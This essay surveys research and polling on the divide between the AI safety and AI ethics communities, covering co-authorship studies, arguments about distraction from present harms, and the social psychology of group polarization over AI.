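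Other complaints are about how researchers have been treated. Some who warned about harmful algorithms suffered professionally for it, often at companies that now invest heavily in safety. They then saw safety researchers gloat about getting press coverage.

Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the danger of uncontrollable AI with insults instead of sound arguments, such as by calling safety concerns a fetish or a religion. They think people who call language models "spicy autocorrect" haven't considered what such models could do as autonomous agents. They also consider it futile to fix biased software while ignoring loss of control. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers also complain that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" doesn't specify what to change in a model.

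Bristow and colleagues withheld a few references, partly to protect individuals, so readers can't trace every complaint to its source. They also kept the people who commented on their draft anonymous because the topic was so sensitive. They did not measure how common each complaint is.

Häggström expected to find the two sides accusing each other equally. Instead, he found that calls for the other side to stop talking came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Safety researchers, he says, almost never object to the work that ethics researchers do, only to being told that their own is harmful. This is one partisan's reading of the literature, but a larger study points the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers from both fields by how they treat the other field:

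- 95.4% didn't engage with it.
- 72 papers coexisted with it, which means sharing venues while talking past one another.
- 59 engaged with it critically but constructively.
- 32 confronted it, in a way that often turns into personal attacks.

Ethics papers were more often confrontational, while safety papers more often showed coexistence and constructive criticism. But fewer than one in a hundred papers were confrontational, out of a total of about 3,500 inferred from the percentages. The high rate of disengagement is less alarming than it looks, because researchers who find a better way to measure bias in a hiring program have no particular reason to discuss superintelligence.

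The asymmetry also doesn't show that ethics researchers are at fault, because people who believe they are losing money and attention to a rival have more reason to complain than people who believe they are gaining them.

A dispute over a quotation shows how hostility between the two camps leads to more hostility. Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that the latter "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström reports that Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison without that ending, and he calls the omission malicious. He can't know their motive, but the omission makes Hinton seem to dismiss bias and discrimination, when he wanted action on both problems.

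Häggström says that ethics researchers rarely explain why they consider existential risk negligible, and that the explanations they do give fail. He therefore looks for psychological reasons for their view, such as a habit of joking about the *Terminator* films or a political outlook that has no place for a danger that strikes everyone equally. He labels this speculation, but it still explains his opponents' view by their psychology instead of their arguments. Safety researchers object to the same kind of explanation when critics attribute their views to their wealth.

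### A false binary

Bristow and colleagues describe two stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and argue that the pair is a false binary. People disagree about many things besides extinction, including whether intelligence can be measured, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous and whether AI companies hold too much power. Answers to these questions may correlate with the stereotypes, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither. Security professionals, open-source developers and people outside rich countries often don't belong to either camp.

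The camps also agree about a lot. People in both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies, such as assessing a system's likely effects in advance. Both also fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

But Bristow and colleagues also find real differences, the most basic being over how likely AI agents are to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps advancing, while ethics researchers consider it negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, money and even good faith, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will wonder why anyone promotes it.

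The two groups also tend to have different values. Much safety research reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while much ethics research gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

"False binary" is therefore accurate as a warning against sorting people into two camps, but the quarrel is more than a misunderstanding. Bristow and colleagues also believe that most researchers would welcome closer ties and that the media exaggerate the conflict. They offer no survey to support either claim, though both are plausible.

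One proposal is to borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls, who separated a concept, such as justice, from the many conceptions people have of it. Someone can accept the concept of AI safety while rejecting a conception in which building superintelligence is humanity's destiny. A critic who makes this distinction can object to a particular conception without condemning everyone who works on safety.

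### What "AI safety" should cover

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety broadly enough to include much of AI ethics. On their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing harmful consequences of AI, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks.

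The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two narrower ones. One defines AI safety as work on catastrophes caused by future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in things like aircraft and power stations. They ask which definition best explains why the work now called AI safety belongs together, and which would do most to reduce harm.

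On the first test, the catastrophe definition leaves out too much. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and a method for seeing inside a model can help people who worry about hate speech as much as people who worry about a takeover. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. The engineering definition instead excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which is central to the field but isn't done with an engineer's methods.

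For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organized around a different definition of AI safety. The community that uses the broad definition chooses which projects to fund and which experts to consult solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two rule out some useful projects in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the broad definition would reduce harm most.

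One worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Some proponents of a broad field reply that it would still put catastrophes first, but only if work on them prevented the most harm. They suspect that other work would prevent more.

The second test is less decisive than they suggest. A community that always chose the most useful project would do better than one that sometimes couldn't, but no real community can rank projects that well. The ranking also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is what the two sides disagree about. People who put the chance of extinction at 20% and people who put it at 0.1% could both adopt the definition and keep funding the same things.

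Harding and Kirk-Giannini also oppose any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But specialization isn't always arbitrary. Cancer researchers and heart researchers both try to prevent deaths, yet they don't need to attend all the same conferences. Their stronger point is that the definition of AI safety affects which experts officials consult.

Even the broad definition of AI safety leaves out some of AI ethics, including work on who may legitimately hold power over others, on justice for people an AI system has already harmed, and on how AI could make life better. For example, a researcher who objects to a company's power mainly because nobody voted for it isn't really asking how to reduce harm.

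### Measuring the gap

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues for research on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They then filtered the papers, first with keywords and then with a language model, which left 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of those papers.

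The study's main measure was homophily, the share of links between members of the same category. Suppose A, B and C work on safety, D, E and F work on ethics, and the pairs who have written a paper together are A–B, A–C, B–C, D–E, E–F and C–D. Five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher are within safety (75%), and two of the three that involve an ethics researcher are within ethics (67%).

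We can check whether 83% is unusually high by keeping the links fixed and assigning the three "safety" and three "ethics" labels at random. There are 20 ways to do this, and on average 40% of the links will join people with the same label. Two of the 20, the original arrangement and the one that swaps the two fields, produce a homophily of 83%. A result this high would therefore occur by chance one time in ten, which is too often to prove much about six people. With thousands of authors, chance alone would hardly ever produce such a figure.

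Roytburg and Miller found that homophily, the share of links within the same field, was 83.1% among authors and 71.2% among papers, which they linked when two papers shared an author. Both figures were far higher than would be expected if the labels were shuffled at random. Judging by the published percentages, pairing authors at random would put only about half the links within a field.

### How the study counted people who do both

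Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to classify papers. They gave each paper a score equal to its safety matches divided by all its matches. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They scored authors the same way, based on their papers. Of the authors with at least two papers, 27.0% scored as pure safety, 22.0% as pure ethics and 51.0% as mixed.

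Over half of these authors had used the vocabulary of both fields, which is hard to reconcile with a "deeply insular structure". Roytburg and Miller say more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but they don't explain how they treated authors who had used both vocabularies.

The published homophily totals count only links within safety, within ethics or between the two, with no third category. In the study, 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher are within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher are within ethics. If these are the only kinds of link, then for every link between the fields there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Homophily is then (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%, which is the published figure. The same calculation gives the published 71.2% for papers,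 and it matches, to within a tenth of a point, the eight other totals reported after removing the best-connected authors or papers.

Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned each mixed author to a side, probably the one that supplied more of the author's keywords. If they had simply dropped the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. An author counts as pure safety only if all of that person's papers are pure safety, so nobody in that category could have shared a paper with a pure ethics author. They have published their code and data, so other researchers can check.

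If that is right, the 83.1% means less than it appears to. A link between two people who each do 60% safety work and 40% ethics work would count as a link within safety, even though each of them works in both fields.

The keywords are another reason for doubt. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "AI in education". A paper on stopping users from tricking a chatbot into swearing could count as safety research even if its author dismisses existential risk. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords wrongly flagged 41.3% of irrelevant papers as safety and 56% as ethics. The language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which side the remaining papers were assigned to.

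Shuffling labels is also too easy a test, because the same papers determine both the links between people and their labels. Suppose everyone writes three papers with randomly chosen partners, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the label of the majority. Two people who share one paper each have a 3/4 chance of getting that paper's label, so they have the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. Shuffled labels would give about 50%. The study's method would therefore find a divide even among people who ignored field when choosing partners. A better test would shuffle the authors among the papers and recalculate their labels. Some of the gap between 83.1% and 50% would probably remain, but nobody has reported how much.

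### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields are fragile. They looked at shortest paths, the chains with the fewest links between two authors. In the example with six researchers, every path from one field to the other runs through C and D, so the fields would be disconnected if either stopped publishing. In the real network, the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The table compares this and other results with those Roytburg and Miller got after shuffling the labels.

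| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paths between the fields that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Paths that run through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Paths through the top 1% after removing 50 authors | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| Paths through the top 1% after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher connected within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |

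The same few prolific authors would lie on 52.9% of the paths between any two randomly chosen groups of those sizes, so most of the 58.0% has nothing to do with safety and ethics. Removing the 100 best-connected people removes the whole top 1%, so no paths can run through them. The fall to zero that Roytburg and Miller treat as a sign of fragility would therefore happen whatever the labels are.

The last row is better evidence of separation, since researchers in different fields are harder to connect than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five links, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics. Ethics research seems to be scattered among many small groups, which is unexpected for a closed camp.

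None of this shows that the names "safety" and "ethics" keep people apart. Co-authors tend to share methods and employers, so a specialist in the mathematics of neural networks and a sociologist who interviews welfare claimants might never collaborate even if neither had heard of the two labels. The names could also have arisen to describe an existing separation.

The study also excludes preprints and forum posts. Many safety researchers publish mainly on forums, as Transformer reported, so the data may omit some of the most insular people.

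Researchers could test the labels' effect more directly by sending scientists the same proposal for a joint project, randomly described as "AI safety", "AI ethics" or neither, and comparing how many express interest in each version.

### The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The most common complaint against AI safety is that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from harm that AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this claim all over the media but rarely in academic work, so they wrote it out as a formal argument:

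1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

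Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, reject most of this. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates about their industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

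They also dispute the second step, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. They concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. For example, people worried about bias may want developers to clean the training data, while people worried about a takeover may think this does little good.

Their examples show that politicians haven't forgotten present harms, but the claim is about whether politicians would have done more if nobody had been arguing about extinction. California's governor signed several bills, but the state might have passed more laws on deepfakes without that debate.

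Häggström uses an example to show when talk of extinction would take attention away from AI ethics. Suppose officials spend 100 hours a year on AI, 20 on safety and 80 on ethics. If safety rises to 40 hours and the total stays the same, ethics loses 20 hours. But if worry about extinction makes officials take AI more seriously and the total rises to 140 hours, with safety still at 40, ethics gains 20. Talk of extinction therefore reduces the time spent on ethics only if it adds fewer hours to the total than it adds to safety, and only evidence can settle whether it does.

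Häggström describes two early attempts to test whether attention to existential risk comes at the expense of AI ethics. Grunewald studied 2023, when two open letters made existential risk a popular topic, and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year on several measures of attention and resources. Häggström notes that this doesn't establish the cause, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had drawn attention to everything connected with AI. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to addressing problems in AI ethics.

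The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a larger test in 2025. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't reduce their worry about present harms. People were much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

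This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines distract people from bias and disinformation. But people can worry about two things at once, whereas foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. The experiments therefore don't show whether funders and legislators neglect present harms, as many ethics researchers complain. A few headlines may also have less effect than years of coverage. To test the claim about money, researchers would need to follow funders over time and see whether those that took up existential risk cut their grants for work on present harms, compared with similar funders that didn't.

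### Barriers and proposals for joint work

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and AI ethics researchers and interviewed 17, mainly to learn why so few of them run studies with human participants. Part of the research deals with the divide between the two fields.

The interviewees who discussed the division mostly thought AI safety and AI ethics had similar aims and different methods. A philosopher said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and had trouble finding experts on the human side of AI to work with. Some junior researchers described pressure from senior researchers. One student's adviser cared only about improving test scores and reaching AGI, so the student planned to slip social questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies involving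 people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

Cost also affects which methods researchers choose. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost $300,000. Cost alone might lead a safety researcher with no hostility to ethics to stick to computer experiments.

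The survey gives some support to Bristow's claim that people don't fit into two groups, since 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others. Yet technical, social and policy researchers rated the severity of four dangers, including human extinction, similarly. That is surprising if the likelihood of losing control of AI divides the fields.

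It may not be typical, however. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, and people who despise the other side probably stay away. The interviewees had also volunteered, and many already had experience of research with human participants. The survey had no questions about labels or insults, so it can't show how much those matter compared with time and money.

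Several proposals for bringing the fields together rest on the idea that they share a problem. Häggström quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want "murderbots" to kill them should get on the same side. Users had just found ways to make ChatGPT produce racist slurs and drug recipes against its maker's wishes. Alexander argued that neither group can get what it wants until companies learn to control their systems. His argument is persuasive for slurs that a company is trying to prevent, but less so when a company could fix a biased product and chooses not to.

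Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also want the two fields to borrow each other's methods. Safety researchers' techniques for studying a model's internal workings could help auditors find bias, and ethics researchers' experience of consulting the public could help decide which values an AI system should follow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

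Bristow and colleagues suggest that more people act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right. An ethics researcher might acknowledge that some recent progress in AI is real, or a safety researcher might criticize colleagues who dismiss discrimination. Bristow and colleagues also recommend testing disputed claims together. The Rosenberg project tried something similar with sceptics and worried forecasters, who learned to describe each other's views accurately but hardly changed their own. Joint work may therefore improve understanding without producing agreement.

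There is very little evidence that any of these proposals would work for safety and ethics. The association's conference is the closest thing to a test, and the interviews are discouraging. One participant called its attempts to bridge the two sides superficial and said they "didn't quite work this year". Another thought safety still dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". Roytburg and Miller note that even this conference puts safety and ethics papers in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides.

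Requiring AI safety and AI ethics researchers to work together could easily produce papers with names from both fields but no shared ideas. A funder could test this by inviting proposals for joint projects, funding a random selection of the good ones, and checking a few years later whether the funded applicants were still working with the other field more often than those who had missed out.

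## When opinions about AI become group identities

A person can hold an opinion about AI without feeling any loyalty to others who hold it. Filsinger and Freitag (2024), in *Asymmetric affective polarization regarding COVID-19 vaccination in six European countries*, describe three steps by which an opinion turns into a social identity:

- Categorization: people divide everyone into "us" and "them".
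- Identification: they feel that they belong with "us" and take on the group's norms and values.
- Comparison: they compare the groups in a way that flatters their own, and often come to dislike the other one.

Suppose an engineer thinks companies should test powerful models for longer before releasing them. People on X call her a "decel", so she notices who else gets called that, starts following them and begins to call the group "we". A year later she reads accelerationists' posts mainly for evidence that they are reckless, although her opinion about testing hasn't changed.

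Labels help most with categorization because they name the category. Critics of the word "doomer" similarly complained that it turns a belief into a trait. But people can know a label, and even agree that it fits them, without feeling they belong to a group.

### Favouritism between groups with no history

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues looked for the minimum conditions under which people would favour their own group. They asked 64 boys from a school in Bristol to estimate how many dots had flashed on a screen, then told some that they were in a group of overestimators and others that they were in a group of underestimators. The researchers had actually assigned the boys to groups at random. In another experiment the groups supposedly reflected a preference for paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky.

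Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could never give money to himself. Most boys gave more to members of their own group. In one set of choices, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to an outsider, or 7 and 1, or various pairs in between. Giving 19 and 25 was best for his own group and for the boys as a whole, but many boys gave up some of that money to put their own group ahead of the other.

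These "minimal groups" had no leaders, history or quarrel, so a name and a trivial difference were enough to produce favouritism. Names such as "e/acc" and "decel" could plausibly do the same. But favouritism is milder than hatred. In 1992, Amélie Mummendey and colleagues found that members of such groups mostly treated both groups alike when they had to hand out unpleasant noise instead of money. Some critics also suggested that Tajfel's boys favoured their own group because they expected its members to do the same for them.

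### Leavers and Remainers

Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows how an opinion can divide people into groups they identify with. In *Divided by the Vote* (2021), Sara Hobolt, Thomas Leeper and James Tilley asked people whether they thought of themselves as a "Leaver", a "Remainer" or neither. Roughly three-quarters chose one of the two names, which hardly anyone had used a few years earlier.

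Labour and Conservative supporters were both split between these identities, yet Leavers and Remainers stereotyped and disliked each other about as much as supporters of rival parties did. People tended to see their own side as honest and open-minded, and the other as selfish and hypocritical. They judged political events differently depending on their side.

The Brexit referendum gave every voter the same two options on the same day, and the AI debate has had no comparable event. The names "Leaver" and "Remainer" also covered nearly everyone who had voted, whereas "doomer" and "accelerationist" leave out most of the public. Nobody knows how many people identify with an AI camp. Researchers could find out by asking Hobolt's question about AI, with several names and "none of these" as options.

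### Vaccinated and unvaccinated people

For *Asymmetric polarization by vaccination status identification during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), Sebastian Jungkunz asked 6,100 people to rate an imaginary person from −50 (very negative) to +50 (very positive). He ran the survey in December 2021, when German politicians were considering compulsory vaccination against COVID-19. He randomly varied whether the person was vaccinated or didn't want to be, and also gave their nationality or favourite political party. Participants also reported, from 1 to 7, how connected they felt to people who had made the same choice about vaccination as they had.

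| Who rated whom | Average rating | Raters who felt no connection to their own group | Raters who felt the strongest connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people rating a vaccinated person | +10.2 | −1.1 | +18.0 |
| Vaccinated people rating someone who refused | −16.1 | −3.4 | −25.9 |
| Unvaccinated people rating someone who refused | +12.9 | +0.1 | +19.8 |
| Unvaccinated people rating a vaccinated person | −6.4 | −2.2 | −8.9 |

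Vaccinated people who felt no connection to their group rated vaccinated and unvaccinated people only 2.4 points apart. Among those who felt the strongest connection, the difference was 43.9 points. They disliked people who refused the vaccine about as much as voters for Germany's mainstream parties disliked supporters of the far-right AfD. Unvaccinated people also liked their own side more when they identified with it, but they didn't dislike vaccinated people more by a statistically significant amount.

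Jungkunz could randomize the imaginary person's vaccination status, but not how strongly participants identified with their own group. Feeling connected to other vaccinated people may have made participants dislike those who refused, or anger at those who refused may have drawn them closer to other vaccinated people. The fall in ratings of the other group is more informative than the rise in ratings of their own, because asking people how connected they feel to their group is close to asking whether they like it, so those answers would be expected to rise together.

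The difference between the two sides may partly reflect the wording. "Is vaccinated" describes something a person has done, perhaps reluctantly, while "does not want to get vaccinated" describes an attitude. The sample also included only 706 people who had received no dose, too few to rule out a moderate link between identity and hostility among them.

Filsinger and Freitag found the same asymmetry without that difference in wording. In early 2022 they surveyed 6,379 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They asked supporters and opponents of COVID-19 vaccination to rate how warmly they felt towards each side, from 0 to 10. Depending on the country, supporters on average rated their own side 6.2 to 7.2 points higher than they rated opponents. Opponents rated their own side only 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than they rated supporters.

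The published measure of polarization makes opponents look more hostile than that, at 2.7 to 3.2 points. It ignores the direction of each person's preference, so an opponent of vaccination who preferred supporters to other opponents also counts as polarized. Filsinger and Freitag also didn't measure identification. Their survey therefore confirms that the two camps felt differently about each other, but only Jungkunz's results link the hostility to identity.

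Filsinger and Freitag suggest that supporters of vaccination saw people who refused it as breaking a social contract and endangering others, while opponents were angrier with governments. Two American studies fit this explanation. In *Polarization in the COVID‐19 pandemic*, Willemsen, Serafini and colleagues (2025) measured hatred of people with a different vaccination status on a scale from 0 to 4. It averaged 1.45 among vaccinated and 0.55 among unvaccinated people. In a second study of 503 people, the unvaccinated expressed more hatred of the government than the vaccinated did.

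If the same explanation applied to AI, it would be hard to predict which camp would be more hostile. People who fear extinction may think AI developers are endangering everyone, but accelerationists such as Andreessen also blame their opponents for deaths that earlier cures would prevent. Researchers should at least ask how people feel about companies and governments as well as the opposing camp. Otherwise, they could conclude that someone who is angry at a company isn't angry at all.

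### Hostility between AI communities on Reddit

On Reddit, some people have sorted themselves into opposing camps over AI, with forums such as "DefendingAIArt" and "antiai". Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts for *Anti-AI in the Wild*, written between November 2022 and June 2026. The posts came from 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and from four large communities for general discussion of it.

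After removing deleted and very short posts, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the remaining 335,600 or so was toxic. They defined a toxic post as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. Strong criticism of AI or AI companies didn't count unless it was also rude or insulting.

| Type of community | Posts judged | Share that were toxic | What the toxic posts mostly attacked |
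|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | Anti-AI people (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | Pro-AI people (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| All communities devoted to the conflict | 64,776 | 30.0% | People on one side or the other |
| General AI | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

People who got angry in general AI communities were usually angry with a machine or a company, whereas those in the communities devoted to the conflict were more often angry with one another. Social identity theory would predict this difference, which is as telling as the difference in toxicity.

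The language model's false positives and missed posts mostly cancel out. On 766 posts that three researchers also judged, 73% of the posts it called toxic were toxic by the researchers' standard, and it found 79% of those the researchers judged toxic. It classified only titles and the text of posts, not the replies, where much of the arguing on Reddit takes place.

Toxicity varied so much from forum to forum that the differences between pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities weren't statistically significant. About 24% of all posts in pro-AI communities attacked anti-AI people (67.2% of 35.6%), while about 14% of posts in anti-AI communities attacked pro-AI people. But DefendingAIArt supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts, so the first figure mostly describes one forum, whose members have an obvious reason to discuss people who attack AI art. Some smaller anti-AI forums exist mainly to mock machines.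 In "clankers", named after an insult for robots and AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked AI systems.

The conflict has grown faster in volume than in toxicity. The communities devoted to it had 124 usable posts in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. The share of toxic posts rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed at about that level. When OpenAI's new image generator caused an uproar in March 2025, the number of posts rose by 141%, but the toxic share hardly changed.

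These results are weak evidence about typical people, because Zhang and colleagues looked for communities that existed to fight about AI. Most of the forums are also about generative AI and art rather than extinction. Only about 2% of the posts from the conflict communities came from "AIDangers", the forum whose name is closest to the debate over catastrophic risk. An illustrator who hates AI images may have no view on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Zhang and colleagues also didn't ask anyone how they saw themselves, so they found hostility that looks like a conflict between identities but didn't measure the identities.

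### How far the American public has divided

Polls of the wider public show much more agreement. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

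Other polls allow a comparison over time, though they asked different questions:

- Pew Research Center asked in June 2025 whether people were more concerned than excited about AI, as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports.
- A poll described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* asked in 2025 whether AI will threaten the future of humanity.
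- YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI's progress, as AP-NORC did, but in late May and early June.
- The AI Policy Institute, a Washington organization, asked in June 2026 about making the most advanced models pass a government review before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked twice whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

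| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| June 2026 | Government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
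| June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

At least half of each party took the worried or pro-regulation side on every question. Two of the three largest gaps between the parties were on questions about what the government has done, which Democrats and Republicans often disagree about regardless of the technology.

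The partisan gap on speed was 5 points in early summer and 22 in September, mostly because fewer Republicans were worried. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax in between, and Republicans may have followed him. But the two figures come from different pollsters, whose findings also differ on age. YouGov found adults under 45 somewhat more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right, whereas Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) says AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The answer options matter too. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% of people surveyed in February were unsure about the pace, while AP-NORC's published answers leave almost no room for people who are unsure.

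Annenberg provides better evidence of a trend because it asked the same questions twice, and 93% of the people in its first survey also answered the second. Between spring and summer, the share who thought the government had done too little rose slightly in both parties, and the gap hardly changed. Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the parties were not moving apart on that issue. But the second survey ended in July, before September's quarrel.

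From 2021 until a 2025 poll found the parties about even, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. Democrats have since become the more concerned party. Because of this change, concern about AI isn't yet a reliable sign of which party someone supports.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has become a partisan issue. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that AI "is not a polarized issue", though it notes some differences between the parties. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* and sorted them into four groups by whom they expected AI to help or hurt. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these beliefs already line up with party preferences. People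 who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt.

Both conclusions can be right, because party can be linked to an opinion without dividing the public into two camps. In AP-NORC's figures, 76% of one party and 54% of the other thought AI was developing too fast. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, someone who guessed that everyone held that view would be right 65% of the time. Knowing each person's party wouldn't help, since "too fast" would still be the best guess for everybody. If the figures were 80% and 20%, knowing each person's party would raise the share of correct guesses from 50% to 80%.

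None of these questions measures affective polarization, so the polls don't show how people who want AI to slow down feel about people who don't.

### Whether party leaders could divide the public

Voters do not clearly favor either party on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a *New York Times*/Siena poll on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

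Party loyalty already affects some opinions related to AI, though. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president. Companies can also become associated with a party. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's scores differed by only 1 point, even though it had quarrelled with the Trump administration over military uses and surveillance. Those scores date from before Trump's allies tried to make Amodei a symbol of "doomerism".

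Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over four AI laws. They found broad early support from both parties, partly because neither had yet taken a position for its members to follow. A dispute over how to define the problem is one thing they say could divide the parties. The argument over what "AI safety" covers is one such dispute.

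Republicans and Democrats never fully agreed on AI regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were already less supportive of it than Democratic ones in 2022 and 2023. The difference may have had little to do with AI, since Republicans are often warier of regulating business.

Political argument doesn't automatically polarize people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Each participant read one of three fictitious political statements or, in the control group, none. One statement promised that AI and automation would bring jobs and growth, one warned of job losses, and one combined the two.

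The warning raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. People who started out hopeful responded more to the warning, and pessimists more to the optimistic statement, so the two groups' views moved closer together. The statements didn't move people to act themselves, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points.

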